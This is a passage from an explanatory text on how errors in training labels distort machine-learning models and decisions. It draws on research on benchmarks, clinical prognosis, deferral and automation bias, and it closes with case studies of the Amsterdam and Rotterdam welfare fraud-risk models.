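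With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, which take both images and text. This difference would be expected if the models trained on ImageNet had learned its labelling errors and so scored higher on the old test. However, the annotators could see suggestions from models while they worked, including from multimodal language models in a later checking phase, which may have moved some labels towards those models' answers.

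Rankings can change much more when errors are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that test programs for turning questions in ordinary language into database queries. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the examples they could check in another. They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 programs. Some moved by as many as nine places, and the seventh-place program rose to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

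A sample of 100 questions is small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. The original ranking on those questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 questions after the corrections.

BIRD bases its official ranking on a hidden test set, so developers cannot tune their programs to it. The ranking is still vulnerable to any kind of labelling error that the hidden set shares with the development set. *SALUS* (2026), which estimates that 37% of the development examples contain errors, compared pairs of programs with nearly equal scores. The two sets ranked these pairs in the same order far more often than chance would predict. Shared labelling errors could explain this, though small, real differences between the programs could also contribute. A bank that tests its model on a held-out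 tenth of its own file has the same problem, because the office made the same kinds of mistakes on those loans as on the ones used for training.

### When nobody can know the true label

Some cases cannot be adjudicated. Many patients are in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, so nobody can know whether longer treatment would have worked.

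In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 such patients. The outcome was unknowable in this way for 1,650 of them (62%). The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled these patients. One left them out, one assumed that none would have recovered, and one gave each the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. Three experts from a panel had assessed each case, and other models used either the average or the most hopeful of their estimates.

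The ten models had nearly equal AUCs on patients with known outcomes (0.921 to 0.927), but their predictions for the other patients varied widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment. The model based on the most hopeful expert put 0.6% of the other patients at or below that threshold, while the model that assumed no recovery put 52% there.

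For 323 patients, or 19.6% of those with unknowable outcomes, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. Recalibrating the scores would not remove the disagreement, because the models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, at least one model put the patient in the bottom third for chance of recovery and another put them in the top third.

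With ten models, many pairs could disagree. Some pairs never differed this sharply, while the most divergent pair did so for about 200 patients. But the test on known outcomes gave no reason to prefer either model in that pair.

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend testing models on the cases with known labels, then comparing their predictions on the rest. Developers should report every method they considered for filling in the unknown labels, with its assumptions. Developers could also train the model to predict something that can be known, such as how experts have assessed similar patients. A bank could compare models this way on the 2,000 refused applicants in the earlier example, counting how many would get a loan under one candidate model but not another, even though it cannot find out who would have repaid.

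The experts' estimates offer a second way to judge the models, but they are not outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a similar group of 2,497 patients. Two neural networks had AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884 on patients with known outcomes. On patients with unknown outcomes, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by 5.

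The second network came close to the experts partly by predicting a low chance of recovery for almost everyone. For the patients with known outcomes, Shen and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The first network scored 0.116 and the second 0.407. Since 68% of those patients recovered, predicting 68% for all of them would have scored 0.218. The network that agreed best with the experts was therefore much worse than a constant guess on these patients, which could not be seen from the AUC.

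## Turning scores into recommendations

A bank turns risk scores into recommendations by setting a cutoff. Suppose it earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €900 on each default. It breaks even on applicants with a 10% risk of default, so it wants to refuse anyone above that.

If the bank applies a 10% cutoff to uncorrected scores from a model trained on the invented loan book, it will refuse everyone with a true risk above 5.6%, because the errors in the records raise a true risk of 5.6% to a score of 10%.

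| True risk | Uncorrected score | Result at a 10% cutoff | Expected profit if the bank lends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.6% | Granted | €60 |
| 6% | 10.4% | Refused | €40 |
| 8% | 12.2% | Refused | €20 |
| 12% | 15.8% | Refused | −€20 |

The applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses have true risks between 5.6% and 10%, so at least 90% of them would repay. Safer applicants still get loans, and the bank is right to refuse riskier ones. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) studies the extra loss from basing decisions on approximate probabilities. Here a wrongly refused applicant loses the whole loan, however close the case was. The bank loses at most €44 in expected profit on each wrong refusal, and almost nothing when the true risk is near 10%, so it may never notice the problem in its accounts.

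The bank can fix the rule by correcting the scores or by raising the cutoff to 14%. The correction matters most when the intended cutoff is low. Without a correction, a welfare office with the same error rates that meant to investigate claims with more than a 5% chance of fraud would investigate every claim with any chance of fraud.

When errors are systematic, wrongful refusals are concentrated among certain applicants. If all the false defaults came from the branch that credits payments late, even an applicant there with no risk of default would score 50%, so the bank would refuse everyone at that branch. At the other nine branches, it would refuse people with a true risk above 10.5%, which is close to what it intended.

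### Mistakes that the records hide

Moving the cutoff corrects the rule for groups of similar applicants, but the bank still doesn't know which of its records are false. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for individuals. It defines *regret* as an unforeseen mistake about whether a prediction is right. Regret for a past case is 1 if the prediction matches either the recorded label or the true label but not both, and 0 otherwise.

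| Prediction | Recorded label | True label | The prediction looks | The prediction is | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Default | Right | Right | 0 |
| Default | Default | Repaid | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Repaid | Default | Default | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Repaid | Default | Repaid | Wrong | Right | 1 |

Regret is 1 exactly when the recorded label is wrong, because with only two possible labels, a wrong label always reverses whether a prediction looks correct. Expected regret therefore equals the chance that the recorded label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. In the loan book, that chance is 32% for a loan recorded as a default, 0.6% for a loan recorded as repaid, and 5% on average.

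A better model cannot lower these figures. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that an institution can reduce regret only by correcting labels or by making predictions for fewer cases.

The 32% applies to loans already in the file. It is not the chance that a recommendation about a new applicant is wrong, because a new applicant has no recorded label. But if the bank automatically refuses new loans to anyone with a recorded default, 32% of the past borrowers it turns away for that reason had repaid.

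Nagaraj and colleagues call the effect on individuals a "lottery of mistakes". In their example, a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of patients get a wrong result, but any of the 91% who test negative could be among them. In the loan book, errors occur in both directions, so any of the 10,000 borrowers could have one of the 500 wrong records.

Training with a corrected loss can get the number of errors right on average, but it still leaves to chance which cases it gets wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues prove that it in effect gives each case its more likely label. For example, among borrowers with a 2% risk, 72% of recorded defaults are false. The method would treat all of those recorded defaults as repaid loans and be wrong about the 28% that are real.

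### Retraining on plausible records

Nagaraj and colleagues estimate which cases are most exposed by training many models, each on a different guess at the true labels:

1. Use *a*, *b* and the true default rate to calculate the chance that each recorded label is wrong.
2. Flip each label at random with that chance. In the loan book, this changes about 450 of the recorded defaults to repaid and about 50 of the repaid loans to defaults.
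3. Discard the result if the number of flips is far from what the error rates imply. The usual limit is 10%, so the bank would expect between 405 and 495 flips among the recorded defaults.
4. Train a model on this plausible clean dataset.
5. Repeat the process, and count how often the prediction for each loan differs from the label that loan had in the same round.

A loan's *ambiguity* is the share of rounds in which the model's prediction differs from the loan's label in that round. Suppose the bank trains 100 models, one per round, and all of them predict repayment for a loan recorded as a default. The loan keeps its default label in about 68 rounds, so its ambiguity is about 68%. If every model predicts default instead, the ambiguity is about 32%. For a loan recorded as repaid that every model predicts will be repaid, it is less than 1%. The bank should review the first loan before the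 others.

Ambiguity requires a recorded label, which new applicants don't have. For them, the bank can use *disagreement*, the share of retrained models whose prediction differs from the original model's. If disagreement is high, the recommendation depends on which past labels are wrong, and the bank has reason to withhold it.

The method depends on a correct description of the errors. The simplest version assumes that every recorded default has the same 32% chance of being false. That is too low for borrowers with a true risk of 2%, and 5.2% of them would still default in the "clean" datasets. At the branch that credits payments late, 83% of recorded defaults are false, compared with none elsewhere. The method can use separate rates for groups or individual cases, but the bank has to estimate them first.

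### Regret in clinical data

Nagaraj and colleagues tested their result on five clinical datasets of 3,456 to 62,916 patients. They treated the existing labels as true, then changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. These errors are missed positives, the opposite of false defaults, but the result about regret applies to both. The table gives the results for logistic regression predicting death in intensive care, using data from 20,334 patients.

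| Positives relabelled as negative | True error, ignoring label errors | True error, with corrected loss | Regret with either method | Patients in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 69.5% |

In the last row, the corrected loss lowered the model's true error by almost 14 percentage points. Total regret stayed the same, but the kind of regret changed. The paper's error rates imply that wrong predictions that looked right fell from 12.5% to 4.0% of patients, while right predictions that looked wrong rose from 7.0% to 15.5%. This is an improvement if doctors are more likely to act on predictions that look right.

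The researchers also used ambiguity to decide when to withhold a prediction. On data about patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood, with 20% of positives mislabelled, they withheld predictions for the most ambiguous 40% of cases. The error on the remaining cases was 6.6% lower than when they withheld predictions based on the model's confidence. However, they could calculate ambiguity using error-prone labels for the test patients, and a bank has no such labels for new applicants.

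A test using disagreement between models is closer to the bank's problem. The data came from 992 laboratory experiments to find stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and included some false positives that arose by chance. Skipping the 20% of experiments on which the models disagreed most raised the success rate by 10.7% compared with using the model's confidence. The researchers counted a statistically significant result as a success, so some of the successes may also have been false.

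### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of issuing the model's recommendation. The audit of the loan book put *a* between 4.3% and 5.6%. If *b* is 5%, the right cutoff for uncorrected scores is between 13.4% and 14.5%. The bank could defer applicants with scores in that range to a loan officer, since it can't tell whether their true risk is above 10%.

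This rule uses only the model's uncertainty. A more elaborate approach, learning to defer, also estimates how likely the expert is to be right and gives the case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the traditional version assumes the expert's ability stays the same. That assumption may not hold at a bank if its officers start to see only the hardest cases.

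Deferring a case may send it back to the people who made the original errors. Suppose the model is right about 85% of a certain kind of applicant and the bank's officers are right about 80%, so the model should decide. If the only labels are the officers' own past decisions, the officers will seem to be right every time, and the bank will send them all of these cases. Deferral is most useful when the reviewer has evidence or instructions that the original expert lacked.

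*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested deferral in fraud review, where analysts have limited time. The researchers used a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of the artificial applications were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the researchers' method divided these between a second model and nine simulated analysts, whose mistakes depended on the details of the application.

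The method estimates the chance that each analyst will judge a given application correctly. It learns this from past cases that were each decided by only one analyst, as in most institutional files. An optimisation program then looks for the way to assign applications that gives the most expected correct decisions within each analyst's workload limit. Training gives more weight to costlier mistakes. In the scenario below, rejecting an honest applicant costs 5.7% as much as missing a fraud.

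| Who decides on the flagged applications | Cost per 100 applications (a missed fraud costs 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects them all | 4.79 |
| The second model alone | 4.58 |
| Model and analysts, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Model and analysts, assigned by an earlier deferral method | 3.63 |
| Model and analysts, assigned by the new method | 3.4 |

Across six scenarios, the new method reduced the total penalty for errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the earlier method in five of them. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and the first model flagged fewer applications, the results showed no clear difference between the new method and either the earlier method or random assignment. At that penalty, the new method's estimates of when analysts would be right were worse than guessing.

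Although costs were lower, 73% of the applications that the analysts rejected in the table's scenario were honest, because a missed fraud was so much more expensive than a wrongful rejection. Knowing that a person reviewed the case should therefore give an applicant little reassurance.

The simulation also supplied true labels, which the method needs in order to learn when analysts make mistakes. A fraud office whose only labels are its analysts' past decisions would first have to determine the true labels for a sample of cases. Alves and colleagues recommend periodically giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases. Otherwise the best analysts may get the hardest cases and appear to perform worse than their colleagues.

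### What reviewers do with wrong advice

A bank may instead show the recommendation to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. This protects the applicant only if the officer can recognise bad advice.

An early experiment found that people often follow a model's recommendations. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Real image-recognition models supplied the recommendations, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

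| Participants' accuracy | No recommendation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Crowds | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Videos about the model's training data, design, accuracy and confidence did not help people resist wrong recommendations, and people who watched the videos tended to follow the advice more often. Participants who knew the most about mathematics and machine learning resisted better than most but still followed many wrong recommendations.

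The models were right on 72% to 93% of such questions in general, so in ordinary use their advice would probably have helped people overall. The advice does harm in the cases where the model is wrong.

Language models can now write an explanation for each recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people who can't easily check the answer. High-school graduates judged whether a language model's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The experiment had five versions, with 25 participants in each.

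| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

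The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each version yielded only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the version with no explanation could easily be chance.

The paper's claim that explanations increase false trust is also weaker than it sounds. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. The authors suggest that people who saw only the answer had too little knowledge to judge it.

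Professionals with access to the original records can do better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a computer fault at the Allegheny County child-protection hotline that sometimes showed call workers the wrong risk score. The highest scores flagged a call for "mandatory" investigation, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those that should not have been flagged.

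The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers later opened cases for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that the call workers had good reasons for their decisions.

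De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and consult the county's records, and that they had learned the job before they had the tool. The fault had put some wrong inputs into the score, but the records still held the correct information. A loan officer has a harder task when errors in the training labels make the score wrong. Everything in the applicant's file may be accurate, so nothing in it contradicts the score. If the officer also believes the faulty manual, the score's bad advice will seem to confirm it.

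### How recommendations become labels

The bank's decisions today shape its training data later, since the people it refuses leave no repayment records.

In fraud detection, a model can also create the records that seem to prove it right. Suppose a welfare office has two districts with 1,000 claims each, all of them honest. Each investigation has a 5% chance of wrongly recording fraud, and the office treats claims it hasn't investigated as honest. (These numbers are invented too.)

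| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations in year one | 200 | 100 |
| False fraud records in year one | 10 | 5 |
| Fraud rate the model learns | 1% | 0.5% |
| Investigations in year two | 300 | 0 |
| False fraud records in year two | 15 | 0 |

The model rates the first district as riskier only because the office investigated there more often. When the office sends all its investigators there in year two, the difference in recorded fraud grows. Dividing each district's fraud records by its number of investigations would have revealed the mistake after year one, when the rate was 5% in both. After year two, the office has no new cases from the second district to compare.

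Reviewers can also pass the model's errors into the next training set. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patients' notes for about eight hours each. When software had already filled in some labels, the clinicians corrected wrong labels but were slightly less likely to fix wrongly marked phrases, and they added fewer labels of their own, though they believed they had been thorough. Levy and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels would partly be learning from its own output and could become more confident in its mistakes.

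*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models a more direct version, in which each new training set mixes cases labelled by people with cases labelled by the previous model. Retraining image classifiers this way made them more accurate but more biased. A bank that checked only accuracy would miss such an increase in bias.

### Protecting the next training set

**The bank should approve some borderline applicants at random.** Lending to a random sample of people whom the bank would normally refuse costs least just above the cutoff. For 200 such loans, the expected loss is about €4,000 if the average risk is 12%, compared with about €20,000 if it is 20%. If the bank accepts one in ten of these borderline applicants, each loan should count ten times in training, because it also represents nine applicants whom the bank refused. The bank should check the labels by hand, since labels with the same error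 rates as the loan book would give a default rate of 15.8% instead of 12%.

A welfare office can do the same by investigating some claims at random, including claims with low scores.

If officers enter their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation, the bank keeps a label that the model has not influenced. It can then adjudicate a sample of cases and count how often the recommendation corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. This takes more time, and the officers' own judgements will still contain any errors they share.

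The file should also record where each label came from. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for medical training data labelled partly by AI and partly by clinicians, along with random audits that include the AI-labelled cases. Without a record of each label's source, a developer can't separate independent judgements from copies of an earlier model's output.

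When a borrower proves with a bank statement that a recorded default is false, the bank should correct the training label as well as the customer's account. But a successful appeal against a refusal does not prove that the applicant will repay. If the bank then grants the loan, it should record the actual outcome later.

Suppose borrowers successfully appeal 30% of the 450 false defaults. That removes 135 errors and lowers *a* from 5% to 3.5%. When the bank retrains the model, it has to use the new value of *a* in its score correction. With the old value, it would estimate a true risk of 10% as 8.5% and start approving people it meant to refuse.

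Appeals also reveal mostly false defaults, since hardly anyone will appeal against a missed default. They come only from people who know about the record and have the time and documents to challenge it. If customers of one branch rarely appeal, their false defaults stay in the file while other customers' are removed, so errors that were random become systematic. The bank therefore needs a new random audit, with enough cases from each branch, before it trains the next model.

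## A full case: welfare applications in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

Amsterdam and Rotterdam each trained a model on past welfare investigations and used it to help choose whom to investigate next. Amsterdam tried its model on real applicants for a few months in 2023 and then stopped. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021. Both cities gave reporters their models and documents, so outsiders can follow each project from the training labels to the results.

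### What Amsterdam's label recorded

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

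The label "investigation-worthy" did not mean that an application was fraudulent or even incorrect. An unexplained deposit may deserve a closer look and turn out to be a birthday present. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so two officials could label the same application differently without either making a mistake.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy". But according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. If both figures describe the same kind of investigation, some applications must have been labelled "investigation-worthy" even though the investigator found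 nothing wrong.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

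### What a score of 0.56 means

A score of 0.56 could mean a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation only if the application is like those in the training data, at least half of which were positive. Caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

If the base rate (the share of positive cases) is the only difference between the two populations, a developer can correct the score using odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. For a score *s*, a training share *t* and a real-world share *w*, the corrected chance *p* satisfies

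*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [*w*/(1 − *w*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)].

Suppose half of the training cases were positive, so that *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1. The score has odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, and the 7% has odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. Of every 100 applications that score exactly 0.56, about 91 would not deserve investigation. For the threshold to correspond to a true 56% chance, the city would have needed to set it at about 0.94.

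The 7% counts the people whom caseworkers flagged, so it includes those they flagged wrongly and leaves out those they missed. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes benefit recipients, wrote to the city that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. If instead every flag was right but caseworkers missed half of the cases that deserved investigation, the real share would be 14%.

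| Assumed share that deserves investigation | Corrected chance at a score of 0.56 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4% |
| 7% | 9% |
| 14% | 17% |

Random errors in the training labels would matter much less. Suppose the city had wrongly labeled as positive 20% of the training cases that did not deserve investigation, and had made no other errors. Correcting for those errors before changing the base rate gives 9.3% instead of 8.7%. The errors would have raised both the score and the share of positive training cases, and the two effects nearly cancel.

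The correction also assumes that applications with the same true label look alike in training and in real life. That is doubtful here, because the training data contained only people the city had chosen to investigate and so had few examples of plainly unproblematic applications. The 9% is a rough estimate of the distortion, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

### Re-investigating the flagged applications

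Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Human experts then re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, so only those applications have adjudicated labels. For the rest, Lighthouse Reports treats the model as correct when caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate. An application that needed investigation but was missed by both therefore counts as a correct prediction.

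The city measured fairness by the share of *all* applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because unwarranted investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It could also calculate the measure in the test from the re-investigated flags and the number of applicants in each group.

The model failed the test. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western nationality. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

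Lighthouse Reports also gives a fuller breakdown for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. The model flagged Dutch applicants less often, but those flags were more likely to be wrong.

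These figures cannot describe a population in which 7% deserve investigation. Dividing 13.70 by 25.86 shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants had the negative label, so 47% had the positive one. The same calculation gives 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Such high shares suggest that the figures come from the training and test data. But 17.68 is 1.29 times 13.70, which matches the 30% gap from the pre-pilot, so their origin is uncertain. Either way, 13.70% and 17.68% are not the shares of ordinary applicants who would face an unwarranted investigation.

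The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the model's pattern, so the model had not simply copied their bias.

Selection could explain the reversal. Suppose each group submits 1,000 applications, of which 50 deserve investigation. Caseworkers refer all 100 of these, along with 56 Dutch and 33 non-Dutch applications that turn out to be fine. In the resulting file, 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases are positive. A model trained on this file would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier because caseworkers had wrongly referred fewer of them, even though every label in the file would be correct.

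That example is invented, and label error is a rival explanation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a research lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. The model had no nationality column, but it could still learn the pattern through other features, as with any systematic error by group.

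### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the cases. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. In the example above, counting each positive non-Dutch case 0.83 times and each negative one 1.26 times would lower that group's positive share from 60% to 50%.

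Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch people than before, and the disadvantage for full-time parents also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports points out that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the true rates differ between groups.

If officials had misjudged some migrants in the training data, reweighting did not correct those labels. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

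The city was satisfied with the results. In its internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, the city described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications. It also wrote that one employee would review each flag, another would investigate if necessary, and a third would make the final decision.

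### The 2023 pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. It ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

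The base rate can explain the extra investigations even if every label were correct. In the breakdown above, the original model flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26% of those who did not. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 Dutch applicants deserved investigation, it would have flagged 31 correctly and 240 wrongly, a total of 271. Caseworkers who flag 7% would have flagged 70. The real increase may have been much smaller, because the pilot used the reweighted model and because plainly unproblematic applications are probably easier to clear than those in the training data. Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot data that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this part of the problem.

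The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points. If both percentages were twice as high, the same relative difference would be just outside the margin of error.

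The pilot's own labels were also imperfect because the review was not blind. Under the procedure in the register, the employee who decided whether an application deserved investigation knew that the model had flagged it. The city planned instructions and training to discourage staff from relying too much on the model.

Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications the model screened. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two methods.

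Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found their screening biased against women and Dutch nationals.

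Data protection law prevented the reporters from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

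### Rotterdam's ranking

Rotterdam's model scored people who were already receiving benefits. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that the city trained it on 12,707 past investigations and used it to score about 30,000 recipients. Around 1,000 people a year came under investigation after the model flagged them.

Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, compared with Amsterdam's 15. They included age, gender and language skills, along with caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance and of how outgoing they were. If such an impression also influenced the investigator's verdict, the model could predict the verdict by copying the caseworker's impression.

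The label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but Lighthouse Reports found that "yes" covered both deliberate and unintended violations. Gemeenteraad Rotterdam's *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), a motion that the city council adopted, gives examples of what recipients can get wrong: accepting a gift, unintentionally failing to report a paid job, or making a mistake on a form. A "yes" for such a person may correctly record a broken rule, but it is a false positive for fraud.

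Rotterdam's account supports the broader reading. The city explained that recipients must report changes in their lives or finances, and that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that nobody was overpaid or underpaid for long. According to the government's answer to parliamentary questions in Tweede Kamer (2021), the city also maintained that the model estimated a risk of fraud and did not detect fraud.

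Some labels may have been wrong under either reading. The city accused Oran, a 35-year-old recipient, of fraud over a loan from a relative, and withheld €6,000. A court cleared him in June 2021 after two appeals. Rotterdam retrained its model every year. If the city recorded his case as fraud and trained the model on it before then, the model learned from a false positive.

About half of the training cases were positive, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. That sample gives a better estimate of the base rate than Amsterdam's 7% because caseworkers did not choose who was in it, although investigators still decided what counted as a violation. Pepita Ceelie, whom Rotterdam investigated twice without finding wrongdoing, scored 0.643 in a reconstruction of the model. With a base rate of 21%, the odds formula converts her score to a 32% chance of a positive finding.

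Correcting the scores would not have changed whom Rotterdam investigated, because the city ranked recipients and picked from the top. The formula lowers every score but keeps the order, so it would have left Rotterdam's faulty ranking unchanged.

The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations, compared with 210 under random selection, and 685 people would still be investigated without a violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a graph of the model's performance for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is slightly too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is small for a system that used so much personal information.

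The training sample was also unrepresentative. Age affected the scores nearly three times as much as any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the sample included only 52 people under 27, while a representative one of the same size would have had about 880. The investigations also came from different sources, including anonymous tips, random checks, the model's own selections and campaigns aimed at groups such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more violations than campaigns did, and more women were investigated because of tips, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if men broke the rules just as often.

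Rotterdam's Court of Audit, the city's independent auditor, warned in 2021 that some of the data could bias the results. It also criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms worked better than the human methods they replaced. The city executive accepted all the auditor's recommendations, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021). The city said it had changed the selection of inputs four times and that its own tests had shown bias it could not eliminate. It paused the model in 2021, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* lists the model as unused since early 2022.

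The reporters had the inputs for Rotterdam's training cases but not the labels, and did not know which cases came from the random sample. They could show that the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, all else being equal, but not how many women it flagged wrongly.

### How much was label error?

Both cities had unreliable labels, but most of the failures have at least one explanation that does not require a wrong label.

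| Finding | Explanation without wrong labels | Possible effect of label error |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's model flagged too many people | A fixed threshold and too many positive training cases | Generous use of "investigation-worthy" raised the positive share |
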